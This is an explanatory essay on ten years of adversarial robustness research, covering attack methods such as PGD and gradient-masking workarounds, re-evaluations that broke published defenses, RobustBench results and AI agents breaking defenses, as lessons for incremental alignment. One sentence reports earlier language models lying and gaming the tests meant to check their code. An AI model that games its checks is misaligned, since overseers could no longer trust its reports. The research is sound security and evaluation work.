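# What a Decade of Adversarial Robustness Research Teaches about Incremental Safety Progress

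## The problem of adversarial examples and how progress on it is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Since 2013 researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In July 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher known for breaking proposed defenses, spoke about this work at the Vienna Alignment Workshop. His audience worked in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. In the talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), he considered what would happen if alignment repeated the history of his own field. By his count, researchers in his field had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years, with very limited progress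 on one small problem. A year later, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), which Carlini co-wrote, still described even the "toy" version of that problem as largely unsolved.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong but a person would not. Carlini showed his audience a photograph of a tabby cat that a state-of-the-art classifier labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that people could hardly see, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

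Adversarial examples matter because they show how a system behaves in the worst case. This is true even when no real attacker exists, and Carlini himself said that nobody stands to gain from making a classifier mistake cats for guacamole. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so they can barely distinguish this system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure can often find it, and if a strong adversary searches hard and finds nothing, the failure is also unlikely to occur by chance.

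Two groups found the weakness independently in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) studied it as a security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They altered a handwritten "3" until a simple classifier labeled it a "7", although the result looked only faintly like a 7. They also attacked a detector of malicious PDF files. Objects are hard to remove from a PDF without corrupting the file, so their simulated attacker could only add them. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear support vector machine (a standard type of classifier at the time) almost every time. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector and instead trained a substitute on 100 sample files.

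Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They could make such examples for every network and image they tried. They made the image classifier AlexNet label every picture in one set an ostrich, with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none. Examples made for one network also fooled others, though the error rate they caused ranged from 2% to 87% across pairs of digit classifiers.

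### The threat model and the standard test

A threat model makes "small" and "on purpose" precise enough to test by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Biggio and colleagues already described their attacks this way, and Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no restrictions can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

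Most of the field's results concern a single threat model. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters ("white-box" access), and tries to make it give any wrong label. The attacker may change all 3,072 red, green and blue values in a picture, each by at most 8/255 of the full range. On the common scale of 0 to 255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. In symbols, the change $\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change to any single value.

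Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard for this test. It uses perturbation limits from earlier work, which are small enough not to change the correct label. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness.

Real attackers would not respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is "highly limited". They argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, so passing is necessary but far from sufficient. Carlini's talk also raises the opposite worry, that an attacker who sees the whole model and can change every pixel may be too strong an opponent to start with.

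### How the attack works

A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is, low for a confident correct answer and high for a confident mistake. The gradient of the loss gives, for each quantity in the calculation, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply. Training takes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attack holds the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Anyone who can train a model therefore has most of the tools needed to attack it.

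The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name says descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.) In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x^t$ the altered picture after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

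On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, starting from a random point inside the allowed range. A pixel value of 120, for example, may move between 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 127 and the slope there is +0.03, the sign is +1, so the step gives 129 and the projection brings it back to 128. A neighboring value that also began at 120 but is now at 118, with a slope of −0.4, moves to 116, which is within the range. The attack updates all 3,072 values at once, then computes a new gradient at the resulting image and repeats.

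Anish Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* runs a close variant that makes a network label an image of a cat "guacamole". It steers toward one chosen wrong label instead of just away from the right one, and it uses the slopes themselves rather than their signs. The limit is only 2/255. The loss measures the distance from "guacamole" and converts directly into the probability the network assigns to that label, which is about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20 and 99% at step 100.

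### Adversarial training

The most obvious defense is to show the model such pictures during training, with the correct labels attached. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits in 2013, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did so with a much faster way of producing the examples. Both reported fewer errors on ordinary test digits. Mądry and colleagues then turned the idea into a precise objective:

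$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The defender chooses parameters that minimize the average loss (the outer minimum) when the attacker makes the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most (the inner maximum). Adversarial training alternates between these two problems. For each batch of training pictures, it runs PGD against the current model and then updates the parameters on the attacked pictures. With seven attack steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

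Training against an attack makes a network robust only if the attack is strong and the network is large. Networks trained against a single large gradient step learned to handle that step but had no robustness to PGD. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every picture to the same class.

Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. They called this performance "far from satisfactory", but they expected larger networks to improve it and wrote that adversarially robust models might be within reach.

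### Why the truth lies between two measures

All four numbers describe the same network. They differ in how much effort went into attacking it, and 45.8% is just the result of the strongest attack tried. This is the basic difficulty in measuring robustness, which is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently as networks grow. Researchers therefore bound it from above and below.

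Robust accuracy, as leaderboards report it, is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. It can only overestimate the true figure, because a successful attack produces an altered image that demonstrates the model's failure, while an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues found that their search at first had trouble evading neural networks because the gradient was close to zero over large regions, which gave it no direction to follow. This made the networks seem much harder to evade than support vector machines. When they added a term that pulled the altered files toward legitimate ones, many more got through.

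Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no allowed change alters the answer. One way to get this guarantee is to pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with a toy network that takes two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The network adds them, replaces a negative sum with zero and subtracts the result from 2. The sum must lie between −2 and 2, the value after the replacement between 0 and 2, and the output between 0 and 2. This proves, without running an attack, that no allowed input can make the output negative.

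In a real network the ranges usually come out wider than the values the network can actually reach, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. The method then fails to certify pictures that are in fact safe, which is why certified accuracy can only underestimate. For any one model, threat model and set of test pictures,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true figure} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy}$$

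The gap between certified accuracy, which is the lower bound, and accuracy under attack, which is the upper bound, varies widely. Mao and colleagues measured both for networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A network trained to be easy to certify had a certified accuracy of 35.41% and an accuracy under attack of 36.02%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about 0.6 percentage points. A network given ordinary adversarial training scored almost the same under attack, 35.93%, but its certified accuracy was about zero because the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on each of the first ten images. That result mostly reflects the verifier's limits. Croce and colleagues find that attacks usually give a much tighter bound than verification does, so the second network's true robust accuracy is probably nearer 36% than zero, though nobody has proved this.

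*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD finds a bad change to a picture but perhaps not the worst one. Certified training minimizes an upper bound, but often makes the model less accurate on unaltered pictures. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model can be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it.

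### Iterative alignment, plateaus and limits

Iterative alignment means making models behave as intended by repeatedly testing them for faults and training the faults away. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on the blog Aligned, lists such faults in earlier language models, including lying and gaming the tests meant to check their code. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, describes the approach in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* as evolving safeguards "incrementally with our models". Adversarial training also works by repeatedly finding failures and training on them, which is why Carlini's question is a serious one.

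Repeating the history of robustness research could mean reaching a plateau or reaching a limit of the approach. A plateau is a period in which the measured result of a line of research improves slowly or not at all. A limit is a ceiling that more work of the same kind cannot raise. More data, a larger budget or a better version of the same method may end a plateau, but getting past a limit takes a different method or an easier problem. Carlini's talk reported a plateau. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising steadily in 2020, but it had barely moved four years later. The flat stretch alone cannot show whether the field had also reached a limit, because a plateau and a limit look the same on a chart while they last.

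## Re-evaluation studies: how published defenses failed

For years, many published robust accuracy figures were far too high. Researchers who proposed a defense usually measured its robust accuracy themselves, with attacks they chose. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so outsiders can check a published figure by running stronger attacks on the same model under the same threat model. Several groups did this between 2017 and 2025. Many of the defenses they attacked lost most of their claimed accuracy, and some lost all of it. Nearly all the defenses that held up were versions of adversarial training.

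### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had switched from trying to classify altered pictures correctly to trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detection. Six of the ten did much worse than previously believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

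One detector was a digit classifier retrained with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the altered digits that Carlini and Wagner made without taking it into account. They then ran the same attack on the retrained network itself, targeting a particular wrong digit, which ruled out the eleventh class. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average than before. The detector had learned to recognize examples from attacks that ignored it, but an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defense, does not have to produce examples like those.

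### Gradient masking, step by step

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Nine of them had no formal guarantee but were said to withstand an attacker who sees the whole model. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, which disrupted the attack's search for errors without removing the errors.

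Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, shows how this happens. A pixel value normally enters a network as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoding replaces it with a row of digits, say ten, where digit $k$ is 1 if the value is above $k/10$ and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.68 becomes 1111110000. The inventors thought that networks were vulnerable because they respond too linearly to their inputs, and wanted the encoding to make the response less linear.

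To attack this network, PGD needs the slope of the loss for each pixel value. If the value moves from 0.68 to 0.69, the code is still 1111110000, so the rest of the network receives the same input and the loss does not change. The slope is zero here and at practically every other value of every pixel. The attack therefore has no direction to follow, so it stays where it started and finds no adversarial example.

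Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation limit. A limit of 8/255 is about 0.031, so the attacker can raise a pixel value from 0.68 to 0.711, which crosses the threshold at 0.7 and changes the seventh digit to 1. If pixel values were spread evenly, more than half of them would be that close to a threshold. The attacker can therefore flip many digits and only needs to know which ones to flip.

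Athalye and colleagues recovered that information with a smoother substitute. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which calculates the loss from the picture, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to a slope for each pixel. They left the forward pass alone, so the attack always saw the true loss of the true network. In the backward pass they pretended that each digit was the amount by which the pixel exceeds the threshold:

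$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/10,\; 0),\; 1)$$

For a pixel at 0.68 this gives 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.08, followed by four zeros. The first six numbers grow as the pixel gets brighter, so the backward pass now returns a usable slope, which is the sum of the loss's slopes with respect to those six digits. If the sum is positive, a brighter pixel will probably raise the loss, so PGD brightens it. Once the pixel passes 0.7, the real seventh digit flips, and the next forward pass measures the effect on the loss.

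This works because the substitute and the real encoding both rise with brightness, so a direction that helps the attack on the substitute usually also works on the real encoding. Individual steps are sometimes wrong, and the attack often needs more steps. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes works far less well, presumably because the attacker is then fooling a different network from the one being tested.

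Plain PGD could not handle thermometer encoding, so its inventors built their own attack to test it. They reported about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used a differentiable substitute for the encoding in their attack and cut these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached nearly 50% in the same study. Adding the encoding had made it worse because the network had trained only against the inventors' weak attack.

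Other defenses hid the gradient in other ways. One resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice helped little with the next. Its developers dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend used an image-generating network to move each picture closer to ordinary pictures. This takes a long chain of calculations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. Athalye and colleagues substituted for the whole chain when computing gradients, and PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

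Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defenses and partly defeated the seventh. They could not reduce the robustness claimed for the remaining two of the nine, both forms of adversarial training.

### Warning signs, and the case of Sabre

A careful reader can find signs of gradient masking in a paper's reported results without running any code. An attacker who sees the whole model can do everything that an attacker without access can do, so the best attack with full access should be at least as strong as any attack without it. In the thermometer paper, however, pictures made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the paper's own full-access attack left it at 80%. An attack with many steps should also beat one with a single step, and random guessing within the allowed range should not find errors that a gradient search misses. Loosening the limit on how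 much an attack can change a picture should never raise accuracy, and removing the limit should make accuracy collapse.

Accuracy that rises under attack is the clearest sign of a flawed evaluation. In his Vienna talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini broke a defense whose accuracy rose to 100% under attack. He did not name the defense, but it was Sabre. The conference, the year, the rise in accuracy and the one-character fix all match the account in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024).

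Sabre filters each input and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. The paper reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the best earlier defense. It also reported about 93% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half the full range. At that limit an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre's reported accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under twenty steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both anomalies when Carlini gave it a screenshot of the paper and a published checklist for evaluating defenses.

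Sabre's authors replied that the filter acts more strongly the more noise it finds, and that ordinary inputs contain noise too. Carlini traced the original result to a bug in the test code, which replaced the filter's gradients with an approximation even though the real ones were usable. After he fixed the one line responsible, Sabre's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

The authors accepted this and released a new version with a rounding step the paper had not described. The slope of the rounding function pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Carlini replaced it, again by changing one line, and the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. A third version rounded differently and appeared to reach 90% accuracy. When he ignored the rounding during the attack and restored it for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%.

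The fourth version had no rounding, and the standard PGD attack raised its accuracy to 100%. Carlini reasoned that if stepping in one direction helped the classifier, stepping in the other should hurt it. He negated the step size, and accuracy dropped to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. In the Vienna demonstration, the same change cut accuracy from 92% on unaltered pictures to 5%. He had no firm explanation for why the gradients pointed the wrong way, and the authors had not confirmed this last break when he wrote.

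### What the 2019 checklist changed

The checklist that Carlini gave GPT-4 came from guidelines he and his colleagues published in 2019. They had turned the warning signs into a list of tests and added others, such as trying at least one attack that uses no gradients and testing the defense with each of its components removed. Their central rule is that researchers who have finished a defense should try as hard as they can to break it, assuming an attacker who knows how it works. Running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because those settings were tuned on older defenses. Attackers must also stay within the threat model that the defense claims to handle.

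Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. All thirteen defenses they studied had code that was public or available on request, while only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete public code two years earlier. Adaptive testing was already spreading before 2019, so the checklist explains only part of the change.

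Published defenses kept failing even after researchers adopted better testing habits. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, almost all of which their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. The new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defense, in most cases to that of a model with no added defense. Twelve of the thirteen teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

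One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. In each layer, the network kept only the largest tenth of its internal signals and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to a picture changed which signals the network kept, so the loss moved in jumps and the slope at any single point was almost useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged slopes over 20,000 random points around each picture to find the general direction in which the loss rose. Robust accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained.

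Another defense tried to detect attacks by adding random noise to a picture and measuring how the network's scores changed. Its developers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, but they had tested it on pictures made with the PGD attack, which stand out because the network is unusually confident about them. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. When they also averaged over the random noise, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector flagged none of the altered pictures.

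Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defenses. The researchers who proposed the defenses had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier one without considering how to adapt it to their own. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, which led Tramèr and colleagues to conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack as a minimum test

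*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test intended as a minimum standard that anyone could run on any defense without adjusting settings. It runs four attacks and counts the defense as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are improved versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and one searches at random without using gradients.

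The improved PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, then restarts from the best picture found so far. One of the two versions also replaces the usual loss, because that loss can mask gradients without anyone intending it. Suppose a network gives its top three classes raw scores of 9, 4 and 2, and the first class is correct. The slope of the usual loss shrinks toward zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Here that probability is about 99%, which still leaves a usable slope. If all the scores were a hundred times larger, the network would make the same decisions, but the computer would round the probability to exactly 1 and the slope to zero. Croce and Hein's loss is a ratio:

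$$\text{loss} = -\,\frac{s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{rival}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes, and the denominator is the largest score minus the third-largest. In the example, the expression equals $-(9-4)/(9-2)$, or about −0.71, and multiplying every score by a hundred does not change it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one of the 49 models without a random component. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In seven of nine tests on randomized defenses, the drop exceeded 10 points.

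Their largest group is 25 networks tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Sixteen lost less than 6 points, and the other nine lost between 11 and 40. This gap suggests two problems. Most authors had used attacks that were slightly too weak, while a large minority had hardly measured robustness at all. The second problem made the published rankings useless, as the five highest claims in the group show. The last row gives the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

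| Rank by reported figure | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.53% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.35% | 21 |
| 17 (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% | 10 |

Four of the five defenses with the best reported results were less robust than a network from 2017. A chart of the reported figures would have shown robustness rising over time, largely because of measurement error.

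### Defenses that AutoAttack missed

A fixed test such as AutoAttack can only set a minimum standard for evaluating a defense. AutoAttack left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% robust accuracy, while the adaptive attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to almost zero.

The gap was wider for "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, collects predictions from several layers, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax takes the third-highest of the layers' adjusted scores instead of the average. There was good reason to take the defense seriously, because when an attacker started from a blank image and aimed for "cat", the result had features of a cat, which researchers had seen before in networks that really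 were robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its authors' code. It classified 88.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 61.8% under AutoAttack. PGD with 500 steps lowered the latter figure to 54.0%. They then attacked a copy of the network that used a plain average in place of CrossMax. When they tested the resulting pictures on the real defense, its accuracy was 32.6%. Averaging over the defense's randomness gave 27.5%. With more steps, more averaging and a different loss, they reached 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%. They used only 100 test pictures, so each figure could be off by several points, but the drop is far larger.

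A simpler test would have shown that the attack was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes retraining the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then running the original attack on the modified network. If the attack fails on any picture, it is too weak. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed this test only 60% of the time. The 2022 paper estimates that the test could have flagged eleven of thirteen weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

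Re-evaluators make mistakes too. An earlier version of the study by Zhang and colleagues contained a bug that let the attack change pictures by up to ten times the allowed amount. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the limit from where the previous one had ended. An attack that exceeds the limit does not test the robustness that a defense claims. Fort found the error, and the team now saves the altered pictures and checks them with a separate program, a sensible precaution for anyone who claims to have broken a defense.

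Diffusion-based purification is a more recent relative of PixelDefend. It adds random noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise and ideally the attacker's change with it. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against these defenses to vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and randomness. Athalye and colleagues had described the first and last of these as forms of masking in 2018.

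In 2025 Kassis and colleagues concluded that much of the reported robustness came from faulty tests. According to the summary in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), earlier evaluators had computed the gradients incorrectly and had purified each image only once, even though the result varies with the random noise. The defenses collapsed when both faults were corrected, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several purified copies.

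*TARO* (2026) tests two standard purification methods against Kassis and colleagues' DiffBreak attack, and both fall to 0.0% robust accuracy. The DiffBreak variant in that test makes broad, gradual changes chosen to look natural, with no fixed limit per pixel, so the result belongs to a different threat model from the usual 8/255 limit. *TARO* also presents a new purification defense that stays much more robust under the same attack. But the defense's own developers ran that test, on a sample of 64 images, and many of the broken defenses once had similar support.

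### Why flawed defenses kept appearing

Authors test their own defenses and want them to succeed. Carlini and colleagues warned in their guidelines that people who have put great effort into a defense easily take a failed attack as proof that it works. Defenders also have the harder task, because they have to argue that no allowed attack can succeed, and a single successful attack refutes them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* compares a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof, which is much easier to get wrong than right.

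Peer review catches few of these errors, because a reviewer who reads only the paper often cannot see them. Finding them means studying and attacking the code, which takes more time than most reviewers can spend on a single submission. In his talk, Carlini, who does this professionally, put the time at two days for one image defense. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the code of 211 published defenses and could not get most of it to work after a few hours of effort.

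Lack of time does not excuse Sabre's reviewers, because the impossible figures were in the paper. Carlini suspects that reviewers are more tempted to accept a paper that claims near-perfect robustness than one that claims a small improvement.

As Carlini, Rando and colleagues point out, academics generally do not count breaking one defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight to thirteen defenses at once. These papers have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses. A defense that none of them tests can keep its published robustness figure indefinitely.

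In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the field's goals. They argue that researchers pursued higher benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, which rewarded improvised defenses that only looked effective. They note that outsiders often broke these defenses with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses were published. The findings of Tramèr and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues fit this account well. However, this is a position paper, and it does not separate the effect of bad incentives from the difficulty of the problem.

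Cryptographers also have to defend against every possible attack, which makes their field a useful comparison. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini remarked that cryptographers had arrived at AES, a nearly perfect encryption standard, in less than six years. After more than six years, his own field was still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He thought the real gain was that researchers who try hard now know how to evaluate a defense correctly. The two fields also have very different standards of success. Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* credits David Evans with the observation that cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attack succeeds with probability $2^{-127}$ instead of the intended $2^{-128}$. In machine learning, a defense that attackers beat half the time counts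 as a success.

### Whether the re-evaluators chose weak targets

People have told Carlini that he can always find a weak paper to attack and that he should judge the field by its best work. This objection is fair for single cases. Sabre stood out because its numbers were impossible. A top conference accepted it anyway, but one case is little evidence of how often that happens.

The larger studies answer the objection better, though not equally well. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven detection papers to appear, so they did not pick the easy ones. Athalye and colleagues covered every accepted ICLR paper that met their criteria, and seven of the nine defenses failed. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had selected, and all thirteen failed. But they wanted a variety of ideas, so they kept only one defense for each idea. That left little room for the many versions of adversarial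 training, which are the defenses most likely to survive. Their result is therefore strong evidence about new ideas but a poor estimate of the failure rate for the whole field.

Croce and Hein tested the broadest sample, taking whatever models they could obtain from recent leading conferences. Some authors did not answer or could not supply a model, which, if anything, probably skewed the sample toward careful authors. For about a quarter of the 49 models without randomness, the reported robust accuracy was more than 10 points too high, a much smaller share than in the other studies. That share is a minimum, since a stronger attack would have lowered some figures further.

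The objection is partly right. The best work survived, but almost all of it was adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues write that every other kind of empirical defense has ended up broken. Dozens of ideas, many of them accepted at leading conferences, added little or nothing to measured robustness. Whether the field made progress therefore depends on how much adversarial training improved, and Carlini answers the objection by pointing to the leaderboard.

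### Automating the attack

If checking a defense takes an expert two days and earns little credit, a program that could do it would remove much of the problem. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents, language models that can write and run code, do this job. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and collected 51 working implementations of defenses from 46 of them. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course, with real defenses rewritten in clean, simple code. An agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures and must return the pictures altered within the usual limit. It breaks the defense if accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

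In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. Success on the exercises poorly predicted success on the real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defenses, while the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

On an earlier version of the benchmark, the best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. It got 31 of them to run on images in the required form and obtained gradients from 22, so 29 of its 40 failures happened before it had any gradient to follow. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that it did not contain. Much of the difference in results between exercises and real defenses thus came from messy or outdated research code.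 Some of it still came from gradient masking, which the agents failed to recognize when their steps made no progress.

Agents built on models from 2025 and earlier broke 37% of the real defenses. That figure is a minimum, since the 63% that survived are not necessarily robust. Cost was already a minor obstacle, as an attempt on one defense in the earlier version cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At that price, a conference could run an agent on every submission that comes with working code. A failed attempt would be little evidence that a defense is robust, but a successful one would show that it is not, because anyone can check the altered pictures automatically.

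## Benchmark records: robust accuracy from 2017 to 2026

RobustBench is the best record of how much adversarial training has improved. Its maintainers accept any eligible defense that has a public paper. Developers normally submit the trained network and the maintainers run AutoAttack on it, so a score does not depend on the developers' choice of attack. If another attack finds more errors, the leaderboard also shows that result and ranks the network by the lower accuracy.

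### What the leaderboard leaves out

RobustBench excludes three kinds of defense because no standard attack tests them reliably. Croce and colleagues rule out networks whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their input as thermometer encoding does. Attacking these networks requires a substitute gradient designed for each one, which is hard to standardize. They also rule out networks that use random numbers while classifying, because averaging over the randomness does not always make the attack strong enough and the network may label the same picture differently between runs. The third kind is networks that solve an optimization problem for each picture, because computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

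Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, show that randomness in a defense can inflate its score. Their defense adds random noise to each picture, then smooths the result with a filter that keeps edges sharp. A small adversarially trained network with this defense scored 67.24% under plain AutoAttack but 62.36% under a version that averages over the noise.

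Croce and colleagues admit that their rules may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if reliable tests appear. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) point out in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that the competitive entries all rely on adversarial training. If someone had found a robust defense of an excluded kind, the leaderboard would not include it. It is unlikely that anyone has, because the re-evaluation studies broke nearly every defense of those kinds that they tested.

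AutoAttack can also overrate networks that meet the benchmark's rules. In 2021, researchers added a new component to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy, and its score under AutoAttack rose to 71.28%, which would have been a record by almost five points. Images made to fool the original network then lowered the score to 64.20%. In 2024, MeanSparse added an operation to the leading network, which scores 73.71%. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. Both additions made AutoAttack less effective without making the networks more robust.

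### The record from 2017 to 2024

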